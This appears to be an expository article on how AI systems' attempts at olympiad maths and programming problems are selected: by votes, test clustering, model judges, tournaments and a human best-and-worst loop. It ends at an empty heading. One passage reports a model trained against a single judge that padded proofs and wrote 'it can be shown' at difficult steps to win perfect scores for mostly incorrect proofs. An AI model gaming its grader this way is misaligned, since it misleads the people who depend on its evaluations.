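# Human preference feedback for selecting among AI solution attempts in olympiad mathematics and programming

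## Generating many attempts and choosing one

Human preference feedback for selection is a way to get a better solution from an AI system that has already written several for the same problem. A person compares them and picks the best, which the system then submits or builds on. The method requires no further training of the model, and the person does not have to be able to solve the problem unaided. Competition mathematics and programming are good subjects for studying the method because the problems are hard, new every year and officially scored.

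The systems in question are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long stretch of working before committing to an answer. A language model writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). Running the model after training is called inference. The model chooses each token partly at random, so it usually writes something different each time it runs on the same problem. An attempt is one complete solution from one such run, whether a proof, an answer with its reasoning, or a program.

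### Three ways to spend more computation

In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways to use more computation at inference. Context scaling raises the limit on how many tokens the model may write before it must answer. Batch scaling has the model write several independent attempts in parallel, then applies a rule to reduce them to one. Turn scaling gives the model the problem and its previous attempt, has it write a new attempt, and repeats this for a set number of turns. Combining the three multiplies the number of tokens used. Five attempts in each of three turns, at up to 32,768 tokens an attempt, can use about 490,000 tokens on a single problem.

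On three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Yu and colleagues varied the token cap from 1,000 to 32,000, the batch size from 1 to 30 attempts and the number of turns from 1 to 10. As each increased, accuracy rose at first and then flattened, and it fell at the largest batch size.

Selection here means choosing among parallel attempts, so it does not apply when a model works longer on a single attempt. In the simplest form, best-of-N, the system samples N attempts, ranks them with a judge or a score, and submits the top one. When the system generates a batch of attempts at each turn, the choice also affects later attempts, because each turn builds on the attempt chosen in the previous one.

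### What the two contests ask for, and what a machine can check

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems over two days, each worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42. Contestants write full proofs, and graders read them. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems in 2025, scoring 35 points.

Some IMO problems end in a number or a formula, which a program can compare with the official answer. This comparison doesn't check the reasoning, and a solution can reach the right answer through an invalid argument. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) describes a blinded audit of selected geometry solutions that all had the right number, but only a small fraction had a derivation that an expert could defend. Yu and colleagues counted a solution as correct only when human experts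 found both the answer and all of the reasoning valid. Other problems, such as Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO, ask only for a proof and have no final answer to compare.

Proof assistants such as Lean can check a proof completely if somebody writes it in a formal language, and they reject any argument that leaves a step unjustified. Johns Hopkins mathematician Emily Riehl notes in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that the start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the six 2025 problems, and that ByteDance's system solved four. But people had to restate the problems to fit those systems, which then took days. No software can check a proof in ordinary mathematical prose as completely, so a reader has to judge it.

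Scoring at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is easier to automate, though not entirely. Under the rules in both IOI (2025) and IOI (2026), the contest has two five-hour days, each with three tasks worth 100 points apiece. Contestants mostly submit C++ programs, which the grading system runs on hidden test cases with time and memory limits. Each task is divided into subtasks. A submission's score on a subtask is normally its lowest score on any test case there, so failing one test case can reduce the subtask score to zero. The contestant's final score on each subtask is the highest score from any of their submissions. If one program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks and another earns 0 and 40, the contestant receives 70.

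Contestants can make at most 50 submissions per task. After each one, they see their score for every subtask and, for each unsolved subtask, the verdict on one failing case, but they never see the test data. Before submission, a machine can therefore compile a program, time it and run it on sample cases or tests its owner has written, but not on the hidden tests.

IOI scoring counts the best result on each subtask from up to 50 submissions, so nobody has to choose among them. A separate selector is needed only when a model writes more than 50 programs or has no access to the official judge. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) kept to the 50-submission limit. In each of up to 50 rounds, its model wrote 20 candidate programs for a subtask. The procedure discarded those that failed the sample cases, chose one of the rest by a heuristic, submitted it and added the verdict to the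 next round's prompt. It scored 343.37 points on the 2025 problems, enough for a silver medal. In the human-selection experiment of Yu and colleagues, the model received no submission feedback, so the result depended much more on the selector's choices.

### The ceiling and the gap

Oracle accuracy is the share of problems on which at least one of the N attempts is correct. The name comes from an imaginary judge, an oracle, that always recognises a correct attempt when there is one. No real selector restricted to those N attempts can do better. Subtract from it the accuracy of the attempts actually selected and the remainder is the selection gap, which Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, call the generation-verification gap. (For a task with partial credit, such as an IOI problem, the corresponding ceiling is the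 best score in the batch.)

Suppose that every attempt is correct with probability p, independently of the others. All N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

oracle accuracy = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has a p = 0.2 chance of being correct and the model makes N = 15 independent attempts, the chance that all fail is 0.8^15, or about 3.5%. Oracle accuracy, the chance that at least one attempt is correct, is therefore about 96%. On average, three of the fifteen attempts are correct, so someone who picks one at random is right 20% of the time, the same as with a single attempt. A better selection method could raise accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

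Selection helps most on problems that the model solves occasionally, and that example is close to the maximum gain. At p = 0.9, a random pick is correct 90% of the time, so selection can add at most 10 percentage points. At p = 0.01, the fifteen attempts include a correct one only 14% of the time, so a perfect judge gains 13 points over a random pick.

A good but imperfect judge captures less of the gap than one might expect. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a judge by how often it accepts a correct attempt and how often it accepts a wrong one (a false acceptance). Suppose these rates are 90% and 10%, p is still 0.2, and the submission is chosen at random from the accepted attempts. Of every 100 attempts, the judge accepts on average 18 of the 20 correct ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so an accepted attempt is correct 69% of the time. With N = 15, the procedure succeeds on about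 68% of problems, and raising N to 1,000 would increase this only to 69%.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how a judge's errors affect accuracy when a small model makes 32 attempts at each grade-school word problem. With a perfect judge, accuracy was 77.2%. Flipping 10% of the judge's verdicts at random cut this to 53.1%, and flipping 30% cut it to 28.7%. Flipping 50% made the verdicts completely random, and accuracy was 21.1%, compared with 20.9% for a single attempt.

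The same measurements show a weakness in the formula. If each of 32 independent attempts had a 20.9% chance of success, the ceiling should have been above 99.9%, but it was 77.2%. The gap is probably mainly due to differences in difficulty between problems, rather than to attempts being near-copies of one another. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) examined five separate sessions in which a small Llama model attempted each of 500 competition problems 256 times. The success rate on any given problem barely changed between sessions, as expected of independent draws, but difficulty varied from problem to problem. An average such as p = 0.2 therefore combines problems the model almost never solves with problems it almost always solves.

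Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model solves half the problems with probability 0.4 and never solves the other half. Its average is still 0.2, but fifteen attempts now yield an oracle accuracy of 50%, not the 96% calculated from the average, because more sampling doesn't help with the impossible half. The correct calculation, which *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses as its definition, is to compute 1 − (1 − p)^N with each problem's own p and then average the results. Bay and Yearick prove that this can never exceed the figure from the average p, and that the shortfall grows as the difficulties spread out. Difficulties on an olympiad paper are spread very widely, since its problems are meant to range from approachable to nearly unsolvable. Attempts made over several turns call for further caution because the model writes later attempts after seeing earlier ones, so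 they are not independent draws even on a single problem.

Even the lower ceiling leaves plenty of room for better selection. In the Llama runs, about 27% of single attempts were correct, 88% of problems had at least one correct attempt among the 256, and choosing the most common answer was right on 45%. These runs used a small model and problems with short answers, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for olympiad proofs, but the difficulty of picking out a correct attempt remains. As *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) argues, sampling makes a correct candidate more likely to appear but doesn't identify it, so the selector needs a further signal, such as a test, a proof checker, or a reviewer with relevant knowledge, either a person or another language model.

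### Where human judgement enters

People's judgements already shape these systems in ways other than choosing an attempt, and the most familiar is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model (a network that assigns a response a number) to those comparisons, and training then pushes the language model towards responses with high numbers. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of training before training on mathematics and code. The comparisons are finished before anybody poses an olympiad problem, and they affect the result only through the model's parameters or a score that a computer can calculate without a person.

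People also grade the submitted solutions. IMO graders mark the proofs, and Yu and colleagues recruited experts to mark their model's solutions against the scoring guidance. This grading determines a submission's score, but it happens too late to affect which attempt was submitted.

The remaining use, and the only one considered here, is selection during inference, when a person decides which of the generated attempts to keep before any are submitted. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe human judging in this role as expensive, noisy and hard to scale. It can also unintentionally become grading. A person who chooses with the official solution at hand is in effect marking the attempts before they are submitted, and any resulting gain is little evidence of how well the same person could choose on a problem with no known solution.

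Any selection, human or automatic, changes what a contest score measures. In Scientific American, Riehl compares it to several students who work on the exam separately, then meet, pick the best solution and hand in only that. She points out that human contestants would probably score higher too if the rules let them do this. The gain depends on choosing well. If fifteen students each have a one-in-five chance of solving a problem, at least one will have a correct solution 96% of the time, but if they submit one at random they do no better than one student alone. The team's score reflects how well its members solve problems, how many of them there are, and how well they recognise a good solution. If an outsider chooses the solution, part of the score is due to the outsider's judgement.

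The comparison with human contestants is a little fairer at the IOI, where they also keep the best of up to 50 submissions. But Wang and colleagues allowed their model 1,000 programs, more than any human contestant writes.

A score therefore means little without details of the attempts, the selector and the grader. After the 2025 olympiad, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the IMO could not validate the AI companies' methods, including how much computation they had used and whether people had been involved. In 2026 Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported full marks from the IMO's own graders, and Xiaohongshu said the test strictly prohibited human intervention, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The rule as Xiaohongshu described it would have disqualified any entry in which a person chose among the model's attempts. Four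 other models also scored 42 out of 42 that month in a trial by the investor Deedy Das, but Jurnalul reports that AI agents graded them.

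## Selecting by votes, tests and model judges

Most systems that attempt olympiad problems choose among their own attempts without human input. They pick the most common final answer, run candidate programs on tests, or have a language model judge the solutions. The methods available depend on the problem, and each can fail in ways that more computation doesn't fix. A human judge could be useful in those cases.

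### Counting answers

Majority voting uses only the final answers. A program extracts the answer from each attempt and picks the most common one. Despite the name, an answer can win without a majority if it has more votes than any other answer. For example, a correct answer that appears in 20% of attempts wins if no wrong answer reaches 20%.

Voting fails when the wrong attempts agree with each other. Yu and colleagues prove that if an attempt is more likely to end in one particular wrong answer than in the correct one, the vote's accuracy tends to zero as the number of attempts grows.

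1. Make B independent attempts. As B grows, the law of large numbers brings the share of correct answers close to p and the share of the wrong answer close to q.
2. The wrong answer's lead, as a share of the attempts, therefore approaches q − p, which is positive.
3. The correct answer can win only if it occurs at least as often as the wrong one, which means a lead of zero or less. The probability of that tends to zero, and so does the accuracy of the vote.

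A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how fast this happens: the vote is right with probability at most exp(−B(q − p)²/2).

Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A vote among five attempts is right 32% of the time, a vote among fifteen 21%, and a vote among 101 about 2%. Oracle accuracy rises with more attempts. Fifteen attempts include a correct one more than 99.9% of the time, so nearly all of the loss is due to the selector. If the percentages were reversed, a vote among fifteen would be right 79% of the time, which is why voting is popular on problems that a model usually gets right.

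The correct answer to Problem 3 of the 2025 IMO is 4, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model Yu and colleagues used, gave 2 more often. Voting accuracy on this problem fell as the batch grew, while on Problems 1 and 5 it rose and then levelled off. The fall on Problem 3 explains why average accuracy dropped at the largest batch size. Yu and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of 0.1, which makes its choice of tokens nearly deterministic. This may have made the most common answer even more frequent, so more varied sampling could change how accuracy depends on batch size.

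Voting still helped overall. On the five problems with final answers that could be tallied, voting over fifteen attempts succeeded in 12 of 25 trials, compared with 8 of 25 for single attempts. On Problem 3, voting succeeded in one of five trials, no better than a single attempt.

Yu and colleagues also required valid reasoning, so after the vote they had the model choose the best attempt among those that reached the winning answer. How much this second choice matters depends on the model. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues collected more than 5,000 proofs written by language models and had former olympiad contestants mark them. On contest problems with numerical answers, accuracy fell by 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by almost 30% for OpenAI's o3 when a valid proof was also required.

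### Running programs and spending submissions

A selector with access to the official tests could keep the program with the highest score. Yu and colleagues used this method as an upper bound, with batches of fifteen programs on five of the six IOI 2025 tasks. Choosing by test score gave an average total of 184.74 points out of 500, compared with 76.99 for a single attempt. Gemini, which chose by reading the code, reached a total of 93.39, achieving about 15% of the possible gain over a single attempt.

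A model without access to the hidden tests can write its own test inputs, but it usually has no trusted program to compute the right outputs. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) works around this by comparing the candidate programs' outputs with each other. NVIDIA's system, GenCluster, uses gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose parameters anyone can download.

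For each subtask, the model writes 5,000 programs, and the system discards those that don't compile. The model also writes 100 programs that generate test inputs and 100 that check whether an input obeys the rules of the problem. The system keeps inputs that at least 75% of the checkers accept, until it has 100. It then runs every remaining solution program on these inputs and clusters those with identical outputs. If the programs in a cluster return nothing on any input, the system drops the cluster.

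Clustering greatly reduces the number of candidates, but identical outputs don't show that a program is right, because several thousand programs can be based on the same misunderstanding. GenCluster ranks the clusters with a tournament, in which the program with the longest reasoning represents each cluster. Each representative plays ten games against randomly chosen opponents. In each game, the model reads both programs and picks the one it judges better. The clusters with the most wins rank highest.

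In the last step, GenCluster uses the 50 permitted submissions. It starts with the final subtask, usually the hardest, and submits one program from each cluster in ranked order, then returns to the top-ranked cluster and repeats. Once a subtask has full marks, GenCluster moves on to the next. Selection therefore depends partly on the official judge, whose results determine when to stop submitting for a subtask.

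Samadi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the submissions from the same pool of programs:

| Rule for choosing the submissions | IOI 2025 score (out of 600) |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning, no clusters | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| Random, no clusters | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs agree most with the whole pool | 314.22 |
| Tournament, random program represents each cluster | 406.49 |
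| Tournament, ranked by average mark in the games | 441.11 |
| Tournament, ranked by wins | 446.75 |

Choosing the largest clusters is a form of majority voting, and on these problems it did no better than choosing at random. This fits the theorem, because on a hard subtask correct programs are rare and popular mistakes can outnumber them. The tournament added more than 130 points to the best of the voting rules. The results come from a single pool of 5,000 programs per subtask, so the difference of less than six points between the last two rows means little. Selecting by length of reasoning worked poorly across the whole pool, but within a cluster it added 40 points over choosing a random representative.

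The final score of 446.75 would have earned a gold medal and 26th place, but NVIDIA's researchers ran the official grading programs themselves, so this was not an official entry. With only 50 programs per subtask, the score was 332.27. As the pool grew, the submitted score fell further behind what unlimited submissions would have earned, so selection became a larger part of the problem. The selection tournament used about 7.3 billion tokens, roughly as many as writing the programs.

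Nemotron-Cascade, the NVIDIA system that scored 343.37 on the same contest, used a different model and far fewer programs, so the 103-point gap doesn't show which submission strategy is better. A stronger model can reduce the need for elaborate selection. According to Samadi and colleagues, OpenAI reached gold level on the 2024 IOI with a specially trained version of its o1 model, which needed up to 10,000 programs per problem and a pipeline of clustering and heuristics. Its later model o3 achieved a similar result with 1,000 programs and a simpler procedure.

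### Grading attempts singly or in pairs

A proof in ordinary prose has no outputs to compare, so automatic selection depends on a model judge. In pointwise grading, the judge gives each attempt a verdict or a mark separately, and the system keeps the attempt with the best result. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two attempts and picks the better one.

On 293 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts matched the human label 85.4% of the time, and taking the majority of five verdicts raised this to 88.1%. Two human judges marking the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. Other models did much worse. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, compared with 53.2% for a baseline that mostly guessed.

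Dekoninck and colleagues tested four models as both writers and judges of proofs, and three were least accurate when judging their own. OpenAI's o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with between 84.8% and 87.8% of those by the other models. Many selection systems use the same model to write and judge the attempts, the arrangement in which most of these judges did worst.

Overall accuracy also does not show which mistakes a judge makes, and false acceptances harm selection most. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested a model judge on 500 pairs of programs for olympiad training problems, each pair with one program that the official judge had accepted and one that it had rejected. When the model judge read the programs one at a time, it approved 96.4% of the correct ones but rejected only 62.2% of the wrong ones. If one attempt in five were correct, only 39%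 of the attempts approved by a judge with those error rates would be correct.

When the same judge compared the two programs directly, it chose the correct one in 86.2% of pairs. Zhou and colleagues compare this with 59.2% for pointwise grading, which counts only the pairs in which both separate verdicts were right. In about 40% of pairs, the judge gave both programs the same verdict, nearly always approval. Choosing at random in those pairs would raise the pointwise figure to about 79% (59.2% plus half of the tied 40%), so the advantage of pairwise comparison is about 7 percentage points rather than 27.

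The results on whole batches also suggest a smaller advantage for pairwise comparison. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 20 programs for each of 192 competition problems. A single program passed 61% of the time, and 83% of problems had at least one passing program. Selecting by pairwise ranking gave 72%, halfway between the two. On the 64 hardest problems, a single program passed 11% of the time and 50% of problems had a passing program, but pairwise ranking reached only 23%. Pointwise grading of the same programs, with 14 verdicts on each, reached 26%. It took 280 verdicts per problem, while pairwise ranking took 40 comparisons. On these problems, then, the benefit of pairwise comparison was mainly that it required fewer judgments.

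### Tournaments and the Bradley–Terry formula

Choosing among more than two attempts requires a way to combine pairwise comparisons. A knockout tournament uses the fewest comparisons, seven for eight attempts, but one wrong decision can eliminate the best attempt. If exactly one of the eight is correct and the judge picks it 86.2% of the time, independently in each round, it survives all three rounds with probability 0.862³, or about 64%.

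Comparing every attempt with every other takes 28 comparisons for eight attempts and lets a good one recover from a loss. For larger batches this becomes expensive, so a system may compare each attempt with only a few random opponents. Then the share of games won is misleading, because some attempts meet weaker opponents than others. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each attempt a rating. If attempts i and j have ratings r_i and r_j, then

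P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_j − r_i)).

Two attempts with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. A lead of 1 raises the higher-rated attempt's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The system finds the ratings that make the actual results most probable and keeps the attempt with the highest rating.

Suppose attempt A beats B in three games out of four, B beats C in three out of four, and D beats C in three out of four. A and D have each won 75% of their games. A record of three to one corresponds to a rating lead of ln 3, or about 1.1. If C's rating is set at 0, B and D are rated about 1.1 and A about 2.2. A ranks above D, even though they never met, because A's wins were against a stronger opponent. The formula gives A a 75% chance of beating D.

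An attempt that wins every game would have an infinite rating, so Zhou and colleagues subtract a small penalty for large ratings, which also keeps the calculation stable. The ratings are still relative, so one attempt ranks first even when every attempt in the batch is wrong, whereas pointwise grading can at least reject the whole batch.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested four of these selectors on olympiad proofs. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem and then judged them itself. In one method, it labelled each proof correct or incorrect, and the system kept any proof labelled correct. In another, it scored each proof from 0 to 7. The other two methods compared proofs in pairs. One ran a knockout, and the other compared every pair and fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the results. People then graded the proofs without the automatic summaries of possible errors used elsewhere in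 the project, so the model's judgments couldn't affect both the selection and the grade.

A single proof was correct 26% of the time. The pointwise methods raised this to 36% and the Bradley–Terry ranking to 47%, with the knockout about three points lower. Pointwise selection stopped improving after about five proofs, while the pairwise methods were still improving at eight. These figures cover only the 60 problems for which people graded all eight proofs. Across all 152 problems, the Bradley–Terry ranking had a somewhat smaller gain of 17 points over a single proof. Pointwise selection probably does worse for the same reason as in the 500 pairs of programs. A lenient judge approves several proofs or gives them the same high mark, so pointwise selection has no basis for choosing among them.

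### Checking, repairing and searching

Selecting among existing attempts can't exceed oracle accuracy, but a judge that explains its objections can also help the model write a better attempt. In a verify-and-refine pipeline, the model writes a proof, checks it for errors, and revises it to fix them. The selector decides when a proof is good enough to stop.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, report that their pipeline solved five of the six 2025 problems with each of three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 came out before the contest, so they can't have seen its problems in training. With the same Gemini model, Yu and colleagues got 26.7% on the six problems with single attempts and 60% with their best fully automatic procedure. The comparison is rough, because Yu and colleagues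 average over repeated trials while Huang and Yang count problems solved. It still shows that the result depends heavily on the procedure around the model, and that a weak automatic baseline can make any other selector look good.

OpenDeepThink applies the idea to a population of programs. In each of three rounds, it compares each program with four others, fits Bradley–Terry ratings, keeps the top quarter and discards the bottom quarter. The model also rewrites every program outside the bottom quarter, using the criticisms it made during the comparisons. A final round of ten comparisons per program picks the one to submit. The process takes about 285 model calls per problem. On the 64 hardest problems, accuracy rose from 23% with selection alone to 50%, and across all 192 problems it rose from 72% to 83%. Both final figures equal what perfect selection from the original 20 programs would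 achieve.

Part of that improvement comes from better programs and part from choosing better among them. To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues gave a rival system a similar budget for rewriting and had it choose by pointwise grading. On the hardest problems, the rival's programs were almost as good, passing 33% of the time against 36%. Its final choices were right 41% of the time against 50%, and most of that nine-point difference is probably due to selection.

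Repeated selection can also lower accuracy, because a judge that tends to pick wrong answers does more harm each time the system acts on its choices. Zhou and colleagues ran the same method on 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields. After two rounds, the accuracy of the top-ranked answer fell from 58.5% to 54.3%, while majority voting on the same population gained 3.1 points. Mathematics improved slightly, and the losses were mostly in the humanities, the social sciences and a miscellaneous category. Each of these three had ten questions or fewer, so the pattern by subject is only suggestive.

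*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof search system from the AI company MiniMax, whose M3 model writes, checks, repairs and ranks the proofs. M3 first writes 32 proofs per problem and marks each four times from 0 to 7. The system keeps the lowest mark, since a wrong proof that passes would misdirect the rest of the search. In each of up to ten rounds, M3 then writes two new versions of each of four promising proofs, one that fixes the specific errors found and one that tries a different route. The search stops early only when two proofs have full marks. Finally, M3 compares the four best proofs in pairs in a knockout-style tournament, with three votes per match.

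Taking the lowest of several marks rejects wrong attempts effectively if the readings are independent. At the error rates Zhou and colleagues measured for programs, a wrong attempt would pass four independent readings only 2% of the time, and a correct one 86%. Four readings by the same model are not independent, because the model tends to miss the same gap each time, so the real rate of false acceptance must be higher.

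MiniMax reports that the search raised M3's score on the 2025 IMO from 27 to 35 out of 42, and on the 2026 USAMO, the American national olympiad, from 26 to 36. On eleven of the twelve problems, the tournament picked a proof as good as any the search had found. On the other, Problem 2 of the USAMO, it picked a proof worth 2 points over one worth 6. Chen and colleagues say that M3 chose the weaker proof for its style. A person who chose the better proof would have added four points on that problem, but could not have improved on the tournament's other choices.

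These are MiniMax's own results, and some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. In the round-by-round scores, the best of the 32 initial proofs on each IMO problem add up to 24 points, which is less than the 27 given for a single attempt. The two totals almost certainly don't come from the same grading of comparable attempts, so the eight-point gain is uncertain. On the USAMO, the best initial proofs add up to 36, the same as the final score. The search later found one better proof, but the tournament didn't select it. MiniMax says that experts reviewed the submitted proofs and found every one with full marks to be complete and correct. Its template for the checking prompt includes a space for a reference solution. If MiniMax filled it in for the contest runs, M3 was judging with information that no contestant has.

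Chen and colleagues say more about what went wrong in an earlier project, in which a model trained for a long time against a single judge. Its proofs grew to about three times their original length, settled into a fixed set of headings, and used phrases such as "it can be shown" at exactly the difficult steps. A second judge checked 30 proofs that the first had given a perfect score and found only 17% fully correct. Choosing the top-scoring attempt from a large batch can't teach a model these habits, because it involves no training, but it favours attempts with the same weaknesses.

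The second judge also made mistakes. One of the 30 proofs concerned six boxes, each with one coin, and a move that takes a coin out of one box and puts two in the next. The judge, which had the reference solution, wrote that the target was impossible because the moves preserve a weighted sum modulo 2011, with weights of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 for the boxes. But a move from the first box removes a weight of 1 and adds two weights of 2, which raises the sum from 63 to 66. The judge may have been right to fail the proof for its unsupported steps, but its disproof is wrong. The proportion of sound proofs among the 30 is therefore uncertain too.

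### Results without a human selector

If Huawei and Xiaohongshu did earn the full marks they reported at the 2026 IMO, having a person choose among either system's attempts could not have raised its score. Less capable models still have more to gain from such selection. On IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, MiniMax found that M3 scored 67.4 without any search and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 90.9. Another OpenAI model did the grading.

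In programming, the best documented results leave more room for improvement. OpenAI claimed 533.29 points on the 2025 IOI, about 87 more than GenCluster, which would have placed it sixth among the human contestants. The top contestant scored 591.23. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also claimed gold-level results that year at the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the main contest for university teams. When Samadi and colleagues published GenCluster, OpenAI had not disclosed the method or amount of computation behind its IOI score, so outsiders could not tell how many programs its system had written or how it had chosen among them.

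## How a human preference enters the selection loop

A person can act as the judge in most automatic procedures, for example by deciding which attempt wins each match in a knockout tournament. Yu and colleagues designed their procedure to allow this. The model writes a small batch of attempts each turn, and between turns either the model or a person picks attempts to guide the next batch.

### The best-and-worst loop

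The loop runs for T turns on a problem x. Each turn has B attempts, each limited to C tokens.

1. The first prompt, p_1, is the problem x alone.
2. In turn t, the model writes B attempts, y_1 to y_B, independently of one another. Each starts from the prompt p_t and stays within C tokens.
3. An aggregation function, A, reduces the batch to a good example, y_pos, and a bad example, y_neg. When the judge is human, A is simply a person who reads the batch and names the best and the worst attempt.
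4. The next prompt consists of the problem and that pair: p_(t+1) = [x, y_pos, y_neg].
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until turn T, and the y_pos of that turn is the answer.

For the main olympiad experiments, Yu and colleagues set B = 5, T = 3 and C = 32,768. The prompt for the second and third turns labels one attempt as better, though possibly flawed, and the other as weaker. It instructs the model to find the strengths and weaknesses of both and write a complete new solution. The judges don't explain their choice or point out errors, so the model has to infer why one attempt was preferred.

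When the model is the judge, it picks only the best attempt, and the bad example is drawn at random from the remaining four. If three of the five attempts are correct and the model picks one of them, the bad example will be another correct attempt half the time. A person who names the worst attempt avoids this. Comparing the human and model versions therefore tests both a different judge and a different way of choosing the bad example.

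Only the pair passes from one turn to the next. The chosen attempt goes into the prompt but isn't a candidate in the following batch, so the judge can't choose it again if all five new attempts are worse. OpenDeepThink avoids this by keeping its top-ranked programs from round to round. Yu and colleagues could have avoided it by adding the last chosen attempt to each new batch, which would give the judge one more candidate to compare.

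### An example with five attempts and three turns

Suppose the problem asks for the largest set of whole numbers from 1 to 30 in which no number divides another. The answer is 15. This is much easier than an olympiad problem, but the attempts can go wrong in similar ways. In the first turn, the model writes these five:

| Attempt | Answer | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | Takes 16 to 30 and states without proof that no larger set exists |
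| B | 10 | Takes the ten primes and assumes that they are the best choice |
| C | 15 | Starts from any valid set and doubles the numbers below 16 until all lie between 16 and 30, without checking that the set stays valid |
| D | 16 | Takes 15 to 30, overlooking that 15 divides 30 |
| E | 29 | Takes every number except 1 |

A and C have the right answer, but neither has a complete proof. The gap in C is real, because doubling the 3 in the set {2, 3} gives 6, which is divisible by 2. The person still picks C as the best because its idea looks repairable, and picks E as the worst.

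In the second turn, the model sees the problem, C and E. One of its new attempts always doubles the smallest number in the set, which closes the gap. If the smallest number is a, the only number above a that divides 2a is 2a, and 2a can't already be in the set because a divides it. 2a can't divide another member either, because a would then divide that member too. But the attempt doesn't explain why the doubling must end. The person picks this attempt as the best and one that returns to the primes as the worst.

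In the third turn, two of the five attempts add the missing step: each doubling increases the sum of the set, which can't grow forever while every number stays at 30 or below. The doubling must therefore stop, with all the numbers between 16 and 30, so there are at most 15 of them. The person picks one of these two proofs and submits it. They don't need to name a worst attempt, because no further prompt follows. Over the three turns, the person has read fifteen attempts and named five as best or worst, without writing any mathematics.

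### Choosing an answer and steering the next turn

A preference determines which attempt the model works from in earlier turns and which attempt to submit in the last. The attempt that would score highest now isn't always the best one to build on. Yu and colleagues asked their judges to consider both whether an attempt met the task's objectives and whether the model could improve it further. A grader might give attempts A and C similar marks, even though C is the better starting point.

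The difference is clearest in another use of the same loop, in which GPT-4o wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's movements during training. Volunteers watched videos of the trained robots and picked the best and worst. When the task was to make a humanoid jump like a person, one volunteer chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground over one that got off the ground by lifting one leg first. Later turns produced a jump with both legs bent, and 17 of 20 people preferred the human-guided result to one that GPT-4o had selected from 30 reward functions. GPT-4o also received measurements from the robots' training between turns, so preferences weren't its only guidance.

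A bad example can help the model avoid a mistake, but the contrast with the good example may be hard to interpret. The best and worst of five attempts usually differ in many ways, including the answer, the method and the quality of the writing. In the invented problem, comparing C with E does not reveal the gap in C, so the model still has to find it by checking the argument.

### When an early choice is wrong

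Suppose the person had instead been misled by D's neat presentation in the first turn and picked D as the best attempt and C as the worst. The second prompt would then present the wrong answer, 16, as the better attempt and label the attempt with the most useful idea as the weaker one. The model might find that 15 divides 30, but it would have to recover the doubling argument from an attempt labeled as less trustworthy.

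A mistaken choice in the first turn can still lower the success rate in the third. Suppose, using invented percentages, that each new attempt is correct 60% of the time when the good example is sound and 10% of the time when it isn't, and that the judge makes no mistakes after the first turn. The second batch then contains a correct attempt 99% of the time after a sound first choice, but only 41% of the time after an unsound one. By the end of the third turn, the success rates are 98% and 65%, so the two later turns repair only part of the damage. The loss would be smaller for a model that relied less on its examples.

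Yu and colleagues found that adding turns to their automatic runs eventually stopped helping and could reduce accuracy. They suggest that a wrong judgement in one turn probably spread to later ones, but they didn't test this by changing a single choice and rerunning the loop.

The paper also describes a mistake by a human volunteer. The task was to make a humanoid run as fast as possible. The six candidates in the first turn had true scores between 0.19 and 5.94. The volunteer correctly ruled out the slow ones but chose a robot that scored 4.52 over the one that scored 5.94, because the two ran in different directions and their speeds were hard to compare. The volunteer's choices in the next four turns scored 6.07, 6.81, 6.36 and 6.98. The final score was higher than that of the missed candidate, but below the average of 8.39 for human-guided runs on this task. One run isn't enough to tell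 how much of that shortfall came from the first choice.

Replacing the volunteers with a program that had each robot's true score gave better evidence of how much misjudgements affect results. The program only picked the best and worst, and GPT-4o never saw the true scores. The average result rose from 8.39 to 9.23 for the running humanoid and from 10.74 to 13.23 for a robot hand turning an object. Results also improved on two other tasks and were about the same for a quadcopter. These gains are uncertain because there were only five runs per task and results varied widely between runs, but they suggest that the volunteers' errors reduced performance. Judging speed from a video is a very different skill from reading a proof, so the size of the loss may be different for olympiad problems.

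### How much information a preference carries

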